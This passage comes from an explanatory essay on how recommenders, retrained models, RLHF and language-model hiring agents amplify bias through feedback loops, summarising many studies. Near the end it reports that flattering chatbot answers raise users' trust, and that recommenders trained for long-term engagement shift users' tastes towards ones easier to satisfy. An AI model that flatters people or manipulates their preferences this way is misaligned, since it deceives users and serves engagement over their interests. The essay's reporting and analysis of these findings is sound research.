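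Without corrections, the popularity of the recommended items rose faster than it would have with random recommendations, and nearly every algorithm concentrated choices on fewer items. On a large set of film ratings, the corrections reduced popularity bias throughout the run, but only at strengths of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They often did little on Epinions, a dataset of product ratings with far fewer ratings per item. The feedback loop was also stronger on Epinions, because its users began with 35 ratings each, compared with 96 for the film users, and the simulation added 50 choices per user to both datasets. By the end, simulated choices made up nearly 60 percent of the Epinions data and a third of the film data.

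In this study, "fairness" means fairness between popular and unpopular items. The outlook may be worse for fairness between groups of people. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of a site that suggests people to connect with. In that simulation, corrections improved fairness overall but left the minority group at a disadvantage in the long run.

In the restaurant simulation, Weng and colleagues tested a simpler correction, tail-boost, which gives less popular venues the same boost in every user's list. They chose the strongest version that reduced accuracy by no more than 15 percent. In Boston, it cut the number of empty venues by 54 to 75 percent, depending on the algorithm. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 percent under three of the algorithms and rose by 1 percent under the fourth. Tail-boost would fail the usual accuracy test, which measures the lost accuracy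 but not how many venues keep their visitors.

They also tried a form of xQuAD that matches the share of unpopular venues in each resident's list to the share in that person's past visits. Its effect on empty venues ranged from a 9 percent reduction to a 1 percent increase. People's histories contain few unpopular venues, so a list that matches those histories contains few as well. More generally, if a system has already narrowed what people choose, a correction that takes its target from logged behaviour will preserve the narrowing.

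Weighting the data, much like the correction for patrols, is another possibility. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that it could make users' choices less alike and increase the benefit users got from them, even with retraining in every round. Weighting requires a record of what the recommender showed, and Chaney and colleagues urge operators to keep one.

### What the simulated people do

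The four simulations make quite different assumptions about people, and about whether something that the system neglects can ever come back.

| Simulation | How people respond | How a neglected item or area can return |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | They have fixed tastes and favour the top of the list | The site mixes in new items every round, but old ones depend on the recommender |
| Weng and colleagues | They always follow the list in the main version | It can't after four months without a visit |
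| *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* | Crime doesn't react to patrols | Residents report crimes there, in half of the settings |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | They pick at random from 30 items | The algorithm has to list it again |

Random choice is useful here, even though it looks like the crudest assumption, because it leaves Holzleitner and colleagues' users with no tastes that could draw them towards the popular items on their lists. The algorithms must therefore be producing the growing concentration from the original ratings. We can infer little from this result about how quickly concentration would grow on a real site. Real users favour the top of the list, which would speed it up, but they also ignore recommendations, which would slow it down.

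Weng and colleagues' figures for empty venues depend most on how people behave, as explained earlier. Their ranking of the algorithms by segregation is more robust. In Boston, it stayed the same when only a quarter, half or three quarters of trips followed the recommendations, and when the researchers changed each venue's capacity.

None of these simulations lets people's tastes change with exposure, so they can show behaviour narrowing while preferences stay the same, but they can't produce an induced preference. The Baltimore simulation also leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols. If patrols do deter crime, that effect would change the simulation's data every day.

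### Models that learn from their own output

Some feedback loops hardly need users. For example, people post photos online, some with tags they wrote and some with tags from a model, and the next model trains on both. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) work out how far a bias can grow this way.

They imagine a set of photos of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing visible to tell the two apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer tags every new photo "nurse", which is the most accurate policy. When those tags enter the next training set, the share of photos labeled "nurse" rises. A model that instead tags a random two thirds of the new photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" makes more mistakes but keeps that share at about two thirds.

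Their main result fits the formula from the previous section. Suppose that each training adds at most a certain bias to whatever is in the data, and that models supply a fixed share of the new tags while people supply the rest. If each new model trained only on the latest data, the largest possible gap would follow this rule:

next gap = share of tags from models × gap + bias added by one training

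The loop gain is the share of tags that come from models, so it stays below 1 as long as people keep tagging some of the photos. The gap can't exceed the bias from one training divided by the share of tags from people. If people supply half of the new tags, the limit is twice the bias from one training, and if they supply a fifth, it is five times. Keeping the old data slows the growth without changing the limit. The result assumes that the way people tag never changes. If they start to copy the model's tagging, their tags no longer counteract its bias.

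Taori and Hashimoto tested the prediction on photos of everyday activities. In the categories that leaned towards women, 70 percent of the human labels were female. The first model, trained only on human labels, labelled 90 percent of the people as female. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 97 percent when models supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95 percent when they supplied half. The initial training therefore added 20 points, and retraining added another 5 to 7 out of a possible 10. In categories that leaned towards men, the labels became more male. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an image classifier whose initial training added almost no bias, 90 rounds increased the bias by less than one percentage point.

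For text, the method of generation mattered more than the number of rounds. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences and then trained it on the results. When the model searched for the most likely completion, the number of repeated quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled from the likely completions, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxic language, the other trait they tracked, stayed at 14.5 percent of outputs under sampling and fell to 11.5 percent under search, although 23 percent of the human texts were toxic. Repeated retraining exaggerates whatever error the training makes, and here the error was to produce toxic text less often than humans did.

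In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) looked for the same kind of growth in gender bias. They trained a small language model on human-written biographies, then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. After each round, the model had to pick the right profession from two options for each of a set of real people's biographies. The researchers compared its success rates for men and women in 28 professions and combined the differences into one average gap, in percentage points.

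| Training text | Start | After 1 round | Highest | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Own text from human openings, same model throughout | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Own text from examples, same model throughout | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Own text from human openings, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Own text from examples, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

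The gap rose in every condition that used the model's own text, but not in the one that used only human text. Nurses are the clearest example. In the condition where the gap ended at 19.4, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often by the end.

The evidence that the bias compounds is weaker than the evidence that it increases. In three of the four conditions, about half or more of the rise to the highest gap came in the first round. Where the gap fell back to 13.5, the model had deteriorated to chance-level scores on a test of general knowledge, so the smaller gap was not a gain in fairness. The results also have no margins of error, and the gaps for individual professions change sharply between rounds. In one condition, the gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's favour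 in a single round.

Proskurina and colleagues propose the gap as an early warning because it widened while the model was still getting better at predicting text, the usual measure of a language model's quality. But they measured prediction on the text used for training, and a model's own writing should be easy for it to predict. Scores on the general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32 percent in the condition with the widest gap, but they also fell to 35 percent when the model trained only on human biographies. So a separate check for gender gaps seems worthwhile, but this experiment doesn't establish that the gap appears before other damage.

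### One score for raters who disagree

Chatbots also learn from human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score, then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. When raters disagree, training on a single score can make the chatbot almost always give the kind of answer that a modest majority prefers.

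Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer short answers and the other 40 always prefer detailed ones. Short answers win 60 percent of the comparisons, so the odds in their favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A standard reward model sets the difference between two scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.41. The difference would be the same if all 100 raters mildly preferred short answers and chose them 60 percent of the time. The scores therefore can't distinguish two groups with opposing preferences from one group with a mild preference.

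The next step decides what the chatbot does with the score. Developers reward high scores but also penalise the chatbot for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. The best policy under these two pressures is:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gave short and detailed answers equally often and β is 1, the chatbot gives short answers 60 percent of the time, in line with the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds of a short answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so 98 percent of the answers are short. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this bias to the penalty and calls the extreme case preference collapse. It proposes a different penalty, preference matching, meant to keep a chatbot's answers in proportion to what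 raters prefer.

Matching the proportions would not satisfy everyone either. With a 60/40 mix of answers, people who like short answers get them 60 percent of the time and people who like detailed answers get them 40 percent of the time. Averaged over everyone, people get the kind they like 52 percent of the time. After the collapse, the majority gets the kind it likes 98 percent of the time and the minority 2 percent, which raises the average to 60 percent. A developer who tracks average approval would see the collapse as an improvement. Satisfying both groups requires telling them apart, as it did with the users who wanted −1 and +1.

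Repeated training can produce the same collapse slowly. If β is 1 and the developers always compare the chatbot with the original reference model, the share of short answers stays at 60 percent. If they use the latest chatbot as the reference for the next round, the odds of a short answer grow by half each round, and the share of short answers goes from 50 percent to 60, 69, 77, 84 and 88 percent over five rounds. The raters' preferences have not changed, and every new batch of comparisons still splits 60/40.

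Evidence of the minority's preference also becomes scarcer. Developers often take both answers in a comparison from the current chatbot. If it gives short and detailed answers equally often, half of the pairs contain one of each, but if 98 percent of its answers are short, only about 4 percent do. The other pairs provide no evidence about which style people prefer.

These calculations assume that the raters' tastes stay fixed. If people get used to short answers because they rarely see any others, the 60/40 split will shift, and the system will have created part of the preference for short answers. Before that happens, a developer can check for disagreement between raters by recording who made each comparison. If the raters form two opposed groups, each rater will give the same answer every time they see the same choice, whereas 100 people with a mild preference would often contradict themselves.

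## Controlled experiments: equal groups, and preferences that change

In a controlled experiment, real people or language models make the choices instead of simulated users, but the experimenter still decides what is true. If every group has the same chance of success, or several copies of a market start out identical, any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the process itself. Other experiments measure what people think or want before and after they use a system, to find out whether the system changes it.

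### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

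The visitors who saw no counts provide the reference system. Salganik and colleagues treat a song's popularity among them as its quality, and measure the inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient:

Gini = average difference in market share between two songs ÷ (2 × average market share)

The coefficient is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. It was higher in all eight worlds than among the independent visitors. It rose further in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them at random in a grid.

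The songs differed in quality, so some inequality would exist even without counts. The comparison between worlds is stronger evidence, because the worlds had the same songs and starting point, and equivalent visitors. Yet a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent visitors. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The operator of a real site sees only one world, in which the hits look as if they were bound to succeed.

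The ordered list changes two things at once, because it shows visitors what others chose and also gives the popular songs the best positions. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which describes a music-choice experiment with AI agents, acknowledges that people may therefore respond to popularity itself much less than the raw results suggest. The distinction matters little for a preference system, because downloads lead to more downloads either way.

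False popularity can become real. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) inverted the popularity figures in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a market could recover if enough people ignore popularity and pick what is best, since their choices give others a reason to do the same. Suppose 30 percent of listeners always choose the better of two songs and the rest follow the crowd. If the followers split in proportion to the last round's choices, the better song's share goes from 10 percent to 37, 56 and 69 percent in three rounds, and keeps rising. If the followers all choose whichever song is ahead, the better song's share rises to 30 percent and stays there.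 The urn model of policing showed the same contrast between proportional and greedy patrols.

### The hiring game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player recommends workers in an invented city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees one job opening, chooses among four applicants, one from each group, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns a point.

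The 20 jobs fall into four classes, depending on whether people associate them with warmth and with competence. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth and janitors on neither. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

Human players gave the groups different work even though nothing about the groups justified it, and afterwards rated some groups as more competent or more caring than others.

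Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with a stratification index, which starts from the entropy of each group's hires. If p is the share of a group's hires that fall in one class, then, summing over the four classes:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the four groups

The entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly and 0 when they are all in one class, so the index runs from 0 to 2. A group with 70 percent of its hires in one class and 10 percent in each of the others has an entropy of 1.36 and adds 0.64 to the average. Wu and colleagues average the index over 30 games for each model and style of prompt.

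The second metric, between-group divergence, measures how much the job mix differs between groups within a game. The third, the group assignment stochasticity index, measures how much the same group's job mix varies from game to game.

| Who does the hiring | Stratification index | Between-group divergence | Variation between games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
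| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with real racial groups | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

"Frontier" here means the most advanced model that Wu and colleagues tested from each developer. Random choice scores 0.25 instead of 0 because each group gets only about ten hires per game, and so few hires rarely spread evenly. People scored 0.84, which is 0.59 above random choice, and the models scored 1.39, which is 1.14 above it. If each group had one main class and spread its other hires evenly, a score of 0.84 would mean that just over three quarters of its hires were in the main class, and a score of 1.39 would mean that about nine tenths were.

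The variation in the last column helps to separate new biases from old ones. The Tufa might be doctors in one game and janitors in the next, which suggests that their jobs depended on luck in the early rounds. If a model already associated the name Tufa with medicine, they would become doctors in every game and the variation would be close to zero. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs stereotypically linked to each group, the sorting was about as strong, but the variation fell to between 0.14 and 0.30 because the models were mostly reproducing existing stereotypes.

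However, the invented names may not have been entirely neutral. To check, Wu and colleagues gave the models one vacancy at a time, with no history, and pooled 400 of these choices for each model and prompt. The pooled scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Random choice would score only about 0.02 over 400 choices; the 0.25 that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, when they present the scores as safely low, is the random score for 40 hires. Some models therefore probably did start with slight leanings. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. It had the highest score on this check, the lowest variation between games (0.30) and a stratification index of 1.79. The main finding still holds, because most of the other models varied between games at least as much as people did.

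Newer and larger models sorted the groups more in every model family that Wu and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, so Haiku's index must have been no higher than the random score. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes in single answers, tended to do worse in the hiring game, so a developer who relied on such tests would have picked the wrong models for making repeated decisions.

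The newest of these models came out in the first half of 2025, so the trend may not extend to current ones, and the 2026 music experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. When the influence was strong, seeing others' choices increased inequality in all 13 of its language models. But in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the increase was smaller than in people. In the hiring game, the two reasoning models sorted the groups much more than people did. The tasks differ, since the music experiment concerns copying other listeners and the hiring game concerns learning from one's own results.

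Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can magnify biases, create new ones or overturn the models' individual preferences. They also found that the effect doesn't grow steadily with group size.

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) simulates a workplace in which every AI agent has a number for a name and an 80 percent chance of success at every task. The agents talked to each other and then judged which jobs suited their colleagues. On average, the largest of four job categories received about half of these associations when the program assigned tasks at random and about two thirds when an AI boss assigned them. An even spread would have given it a quarter. The paper reports these shares multiplied by the natural logarithm of four, which gives scores of about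 0.7 and 0.9. The boss always took over after a period of random assignment, so some of the increase may come from the agents' longer history together.

### Too little exploration

Wu and colleagues attribute the sorting to insufficient exploration. A manager who has just seen a Tufa succeed as a doctor can exploit that result by hiring another Tufa, or explore by hiring a Weki. The first hire succeeds nine times in ten, so the manager has little reason to experiment and never learns that the Weki are just as good. Similarly, an officer in the urn model learns nothing about an area they never patrol.

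Sticking with the first success doesn't lower a manager's expected score in the game, because every possible strategy earns 36 points on average. A manager who suspected that some other group was perfect for the job could hope to gain only 10 percentage points by finding it. Sorting harms the groups, but the score doesn't include that harm, so a model that is better at maximising points need not sort them less.

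If this explanation is right, failure should push the player to explore. Wu and colleagues cut everyone's success rate to 10 percent, and the sorting decreased but usually stayed above the random score. They then gave GPT-4o, the fairest model at that rate, more realistic success rates, from 6 to 87 percent depending on the job. Its index rose to 0.82, or to 0.60 when it wrote out its reasoning. So early success explains much of the sorting but probably not all of it.

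Wu and colleagues also tested groups that really differ. Each group had a 90 percent chance of success in its best class of jobs, and 85, 80 and 75 percent in the others. After 40 rounds, the models named the best group for a job 26.3 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, and doubling the rounds didn't help. They attribute this to a failure to explore, but even a player who tried every group equally would hire each one only about five times per class in 80 rounds, and it would take roughly 100 hires of each group to tell 90 percent from 75 percent reliably. The test shows that the models formed opinions without enough evidence, but better exploration could not have supplied enough either.

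Most of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried had limited effects:

| Change to the game | Effect on sorting |
|---|---|
| Making the model's output more random | No significant change in three of four models |
| Asking the model to reason in writing first | Slightly less sorting, often not significantly |
| Asking for fairness, or describing a city that values diversity | Worked for some models |
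| Giving applicants' age and education as well as their group | Index fell by 0.70 on average |
| Giving their hair colour and tattoo shape instead | Index fell by 0.42 on average |
| Paying a bonus for variety | Nearly all models fell below the random score |

The two tests of extra information used a version of the game about resettling refugees, where the models sorted ethnic groups by region. Extra details gave the models other ways to explain a success or failure, and relevant details helped more.

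The bonus adds 1 ÷ (1 + earlier hires of that group in that class of jobs) to the points for each hire. A group's first hire in a class earns a full extra point, its second earns half a point and its third earns a third. The bonus worked best by far, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted the groups. But it rewards the same evenness that the index measures, so the result mainly shows that the models follow a clear incentive.

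When groups really suit different jobs, the bonus also reduces the number of successful hires, as Wu and colleagues found in another version of the game. This loss should be smaller in a longer game, because the bonus fades. Suppose one group is 15 percentage points less likely to succeed than the best one, which already has many hires. The bonus offsets this difference only for the weaker group's first six hires in a class. After that, a manager who knew the success rates would go back to the best group. A temporary payment for trying the neglected option is therefore easier to defend than a permanent quota, at least when nobody knows in advance whether the groups differ.

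### What people learn from a biased system

In the hiring game, the decision-maker's beliefs change while the applicants stay the same, but a preference system can also change its users. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using tasks with a right answer so that they could measure errors exactly.

Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled 65 percent of new sets "more sad". Another 50 people then did the task, seeing the classifier's label for each set after giving their own answer. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before they saw any of the classifier's labels,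 and 61.4 percent of the time in the last of six blocks. They had learned the classifier's bias and were applying it to sets before they saw its labels for them.

The bias didn't grow when people replaced the classifier in the chain. The result depended on whether the answers were labeled as coming from a person or an AI, as well as on the answers themselves. Participants who believed that the classifier was a person ended at 55.3 percent, and those who believed that human answers came from an AI ended at 54.6 percent.

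The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it classified every set as sad. The bias was the only pattern in the random answers, so the classifier was most accurate when it always gave the slightly more common answer. The same was true of the model that tagged every healthcare worker "nurse".

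One pass through this loop increased the bias from 3 points to more than 11, a factor of nearly four. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the new answers. The factor must eventually fall, since the bias can't exceed 50 points, but the experiment can't show how soon.

The same kind of learning can also help people. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points on average made participants' estimates more biased, and one that was always right made them more accurate. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

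Glickman and Sharot then asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photos of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. One hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these images. Their choice of White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent, while in a control group that saw abstract patterns it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points. How long the effect lasts is unknown, and participants may have taken the pictures as information about who does the job.

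Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, studied both halves of such a loop. They searched Google Images for "person" in the local language of 37 countries, and repeated the search three months later in 52. Both times, the results showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality. This is a correlation across countries, so it can't establish that inequality caused the skew.

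For the other half, they ran an experiment with 130 Americans and four occupations that few people know, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Participants saw search results with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers of each, the proportions the researchers had found for "person" in the most unequal and most equal countries. After the balanced results, 58 percent of answers named a woman as the more typical worker, compared with 31 percent after the male-dominated ones. When participants then chose between a male and a female applicant, they picked the woman about 64 percent of the time after balanced results and 39 percent after male-dominated ones.

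The male-dominated results hardly changed people's beliefs, because people had already assumed that the workers were men. Nearly all of the change came from the balanced results. The biased search therefore seemed harmless when judged against people's earlier beliefs, although it kept women out of jobs compared with a balanced search. In a follow-up with a separate group, male-dominated results did strengthen the assumption, so the comparison with earlier beliefs is less settled than the comparison with a balanced search.

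The effects are probably smaller for familiar jobs. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites an earlier study by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7 percent. No one fed the participants' choices back into a search engine, so the hiring experiment, like the one with faces, covers only part of a loop.

These experiments all measure beliefs and judgements, but there is some evidence that systems can also change what people want. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers from chatbots can make people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, and can increase their trust in the chatbot and their preference for it. If developers train the next chatbot on those users' ratings, the ratings will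 favour more flattery.

### Predicting a change in taste before launch

An operator would prefer to learn about such changes before millions of people use a system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating them from existing logs. They start by assuming a rule that connects preferences to choices:

chance of choosing an item ∝ e^(β × value of the item to the user)

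A higher β means users choose their favourite more consistently. A neural network takes a user's history of lists and choices and estimates the preferences that best explain the next choice. To test a new recommender, the operator lets it pick a list, uses the rule to simulate the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

The operator also has to decide which changes are a problem, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two alternatives. One is what the user wanted at the start. The other is what the user would have come to want with random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. They score the chosen items by each set of preferences:

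| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender won easily when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its choices had no value when judged by the preferences users started with. It had moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The penalty largely prevented this shift, but it cut engagement by 30 percent. That is more than the "slight expense" Carroll and colleagues describe, and it could be hard to persuade a company to accept it.

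These results come from simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that recommenders could gain by changing users' tastes. The method ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated a manipulative one that lacked the penalty. That recommender's three scores added up to an estimated 7.2, about twice the correct total of 3.4. On a real site, nobody could check the estimates this way, because the logs don't record preferences.

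### Preferences formed under narrow options

Philosophers were arguing about induced preferences long before recommender systems existed. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available without the person intending it. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content, and from trying two things and learning which is better. He argues that satisfying adaptive preferences is a poor test of a social arrangement, because the arrangement may have produced those preferences by restricting people's options.

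The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women's lives in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Some of the women she discusses accepted severe malnutrition or lower pay than men without protest, having known nothing else. She concludes that a society should be judged by what people are able to do and be, since their satisfaction may reflect low expectations.

Suppose that on the invented job site, five years of seeing few engineering adverts have lowered women's application rate from 8 to 5 percent, while men's is still 10 percent. If random order starts today and everyone sees 50 engineering adverts, men send an average of 5 applications each and women send 2.5, so the preference-driven gap is 2.5 applications. If random order had been in place all along and had kept women's rate at 8 percent, the gap would be 1. The other 1.5 applications result from an induced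 preference, and the dispute is about whether to count that preference as part of what women want.

One reply is that all preferences have causes. Parents, schools, friends and advertising shaped these women's interests before they ever opened the site, and random order would have shaped them too. If an outside cause disqualified a preference, there would be no preferences left to respect. This is a good argument against looking for a "true" preference untouched by influence. It also counts against calling the effect of random recommendations "natural", since a random list from a catalogue full of nursing jobs is mostly nursing jobs.

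Some causes may still be more acceptable than others. In the experiment with moving dots, both algorithms changed people's judgement by the same amount, but one made them more accurate and the other less. We can tell those influences apart because we know how many dots moved to the right. We have no correct answer to compare against for how much a woman should want to be an engineer, so we need some other test for the job site.

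Elster's account suggests widening the options to see whether the preference changes back. The site could show a random half of these women more engineering adverts for several months. If their application rate climbed back to 8 percent, that would be good evidence that narrow exposure had been holding it down. The site would have induced a new preference in place of the old one, as a defender of the reply could object, but the women would now be choosing with more knowledge of both kinds of job. If the rate stayed at 5 percent, the result would be harder to interpret, because some induced preferences may be permanent.

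Asking the women directly would not settle the question either. Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, and someone who has never seen an advert can't say how she would have responded to it.

The reply doesn't answer a narrower objection to counting induced preferences. Suppose the site cites the 5 percent rate as proof that it was right to show women fewer engineering adverts. If it had shown them more, the rate might have stayed at 8 percent, and the site could have cited that as proof that showing more was right. If each policy creates the preference that supports it, we can't use those preferences to judge which policy is better, even if the women's present tastes are genuine.

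The objection doesn't justify overruling those tastes either. A woman who would rather not apply for engineering jobs has the right to ignore them whatever caused her preference, and a site that pushed her to apply would be treating her as if she didn't know what she wanted. The site can respect her current choices without counting them as evidence that it has served her well.

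## Splitting a gap with records of what people saw and chose

Few operators have run an experiment that separates what people want from what the system showed them, but nearly all keep logs. If a log records only people's choices, the operator can compare those choices with the recommendations that the algorithm derives from them. If it also records what the system showed them, the operator can split a gap between groups into a part that comes from exposure and a part that comes from choice. Both calculations are simple, but the results are easy to misinterpret.

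### Comparing past choices with recommendations

Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, measure how far an algorithm departs from the choices it learned from. For each group of users and each category of items, they calculate:

preference ratio = the group's choices in the category ÷ all the group's choices

bias = preference ratio ÷ the category's share of all items

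bias disparity = (bias in the recommendations − bias in the past choices) ÷ bias in the past choices

They applied these formulas to MovieLens 1M, a million film ratings from a research site, using 981 men and 278 women who had rated many action and romance films. Romances were 48 percent of the films but 28 percent of the men's choices, which gives a bias of 0.58. A nearest-neighbour algorithm, which recommends what similar users chose, lowered it to 0.28, so the bias disparity was about −0.5. The women's choices were evenly split between the two genres, and their bias towards romance fell from 1.03 to 0.85. Both groups therefore got a larger share of action films than they had chosen. The men's lists changed more, so the gap between men and women in the share of romances grew from 22 percentage points to about 27.

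Tsintzou and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of men and women and concluded that the difference in group size was not responsible. That seems too strong, because the shift in the women's recommendations was about 40 percent smaller in the balanced test. In their simulations, the algorithm weakened mild preferences and strengthened those above a preference ratio of about 60 percent. A group with no preference took on the other group's tastes.

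Other algorithms gave different results on the same films. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) compared eight and found that nearest-neighbour methods pushed both sexes towards action films. Two methods that summarise ratings with a few hidden factors, BiasedMF and SVD++, moved both sexes towards an even split. Lin and colleagues consider this fairer to women, but these two methods were by far the least accurate, scoring 0.20 and 0.17 on a measure of ranking quality where the best algorithm scored 0.62. A random list would also be about half action films, so the two methods may have dampened preferences because they predicted them badly.

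The ranking of algorithms doesn't carry over to other data either. Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019) found in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation* that nearest-neighbour methods did better than the alternatives on reviews from the business directory Yelp. They attribute this to the unusually active reviewers in their data.

Later researchers turned the comparison into a target for recommenders to meet. A calibrated recommender gives someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films a list that is about 70 percent romance. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on the idea and found only one test on a live system. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* and similar work compare the popularity of recommended items with that of the items in users' histories.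 Surprisingly, in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), the standard recommender's suggestions for MovieLens users were mostly less popular than the films those users had rated.

All these comparisons treat past choices as the standard, although an earlier version of the system may have shaped those choices. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens on MovieLens. New users rate 15 films from a small pool of mostly well-known titles, and the site uses those ratings to decide which films to ask them to rate next. The paper studied ratings from 2015 to 2018, but the older ratings in MovieLens 1M probably have the same problem, because the site ordered films strictly by predicted rating at the time.

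On the invented job site, men sent an average of 6 engineering applications each in the second month, and women sent 3.2. An algorithm that reproduced this pattern in the third month would have a bias disparity of zero, even though the site's choice of adverts had produced most of the gap. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach similarly warn that calibration on a job platform may preserve an existing bias.

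### Exposure and choice on the job site

A record of exposure makes it possible to split that gap. Of every 100 adverts, the average man saw 60 for engineering jobs and the average woman 40, and they applied to 10 and 8 percent of them. To split the resulting gap of 2.8 percentage points, we multiply the difference in each quantity by the average of the other:

exposure part = (60 − 40) × 9% = 1.8

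choice part = (10% − 8%) × 50 = 1.0

Using averages is a convention. If we multiply the extra exposure by the women's rate of 8 percent, the exposure part is 1.6 points and the choice part is 1.2. If we use the men's rate, the parts are 2.0 and 0.8. The results differ because 0.4 points of the gap exist only when the groups differ in both exposure and choice. Using averages splits those 0.4 points equally between the two parts.

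The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 as a way to compare rates between populations with different compositions. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied a similar split to wages:

wage gap = difference in characteristics × men's return + women's characteristics × difference in returns

A characteristic might be years of schooling, and its return is the extra pay for each year. Researchers often read the second term as a sign of discrimination, since it reflects different pay for the same schooling. On the job site, the first term is the more suspect one, because the site controls which jobs people see. The arithmetic is the same in both cases and can't show whether either term reflects unfair treatment.

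### Why the choice part can mislead

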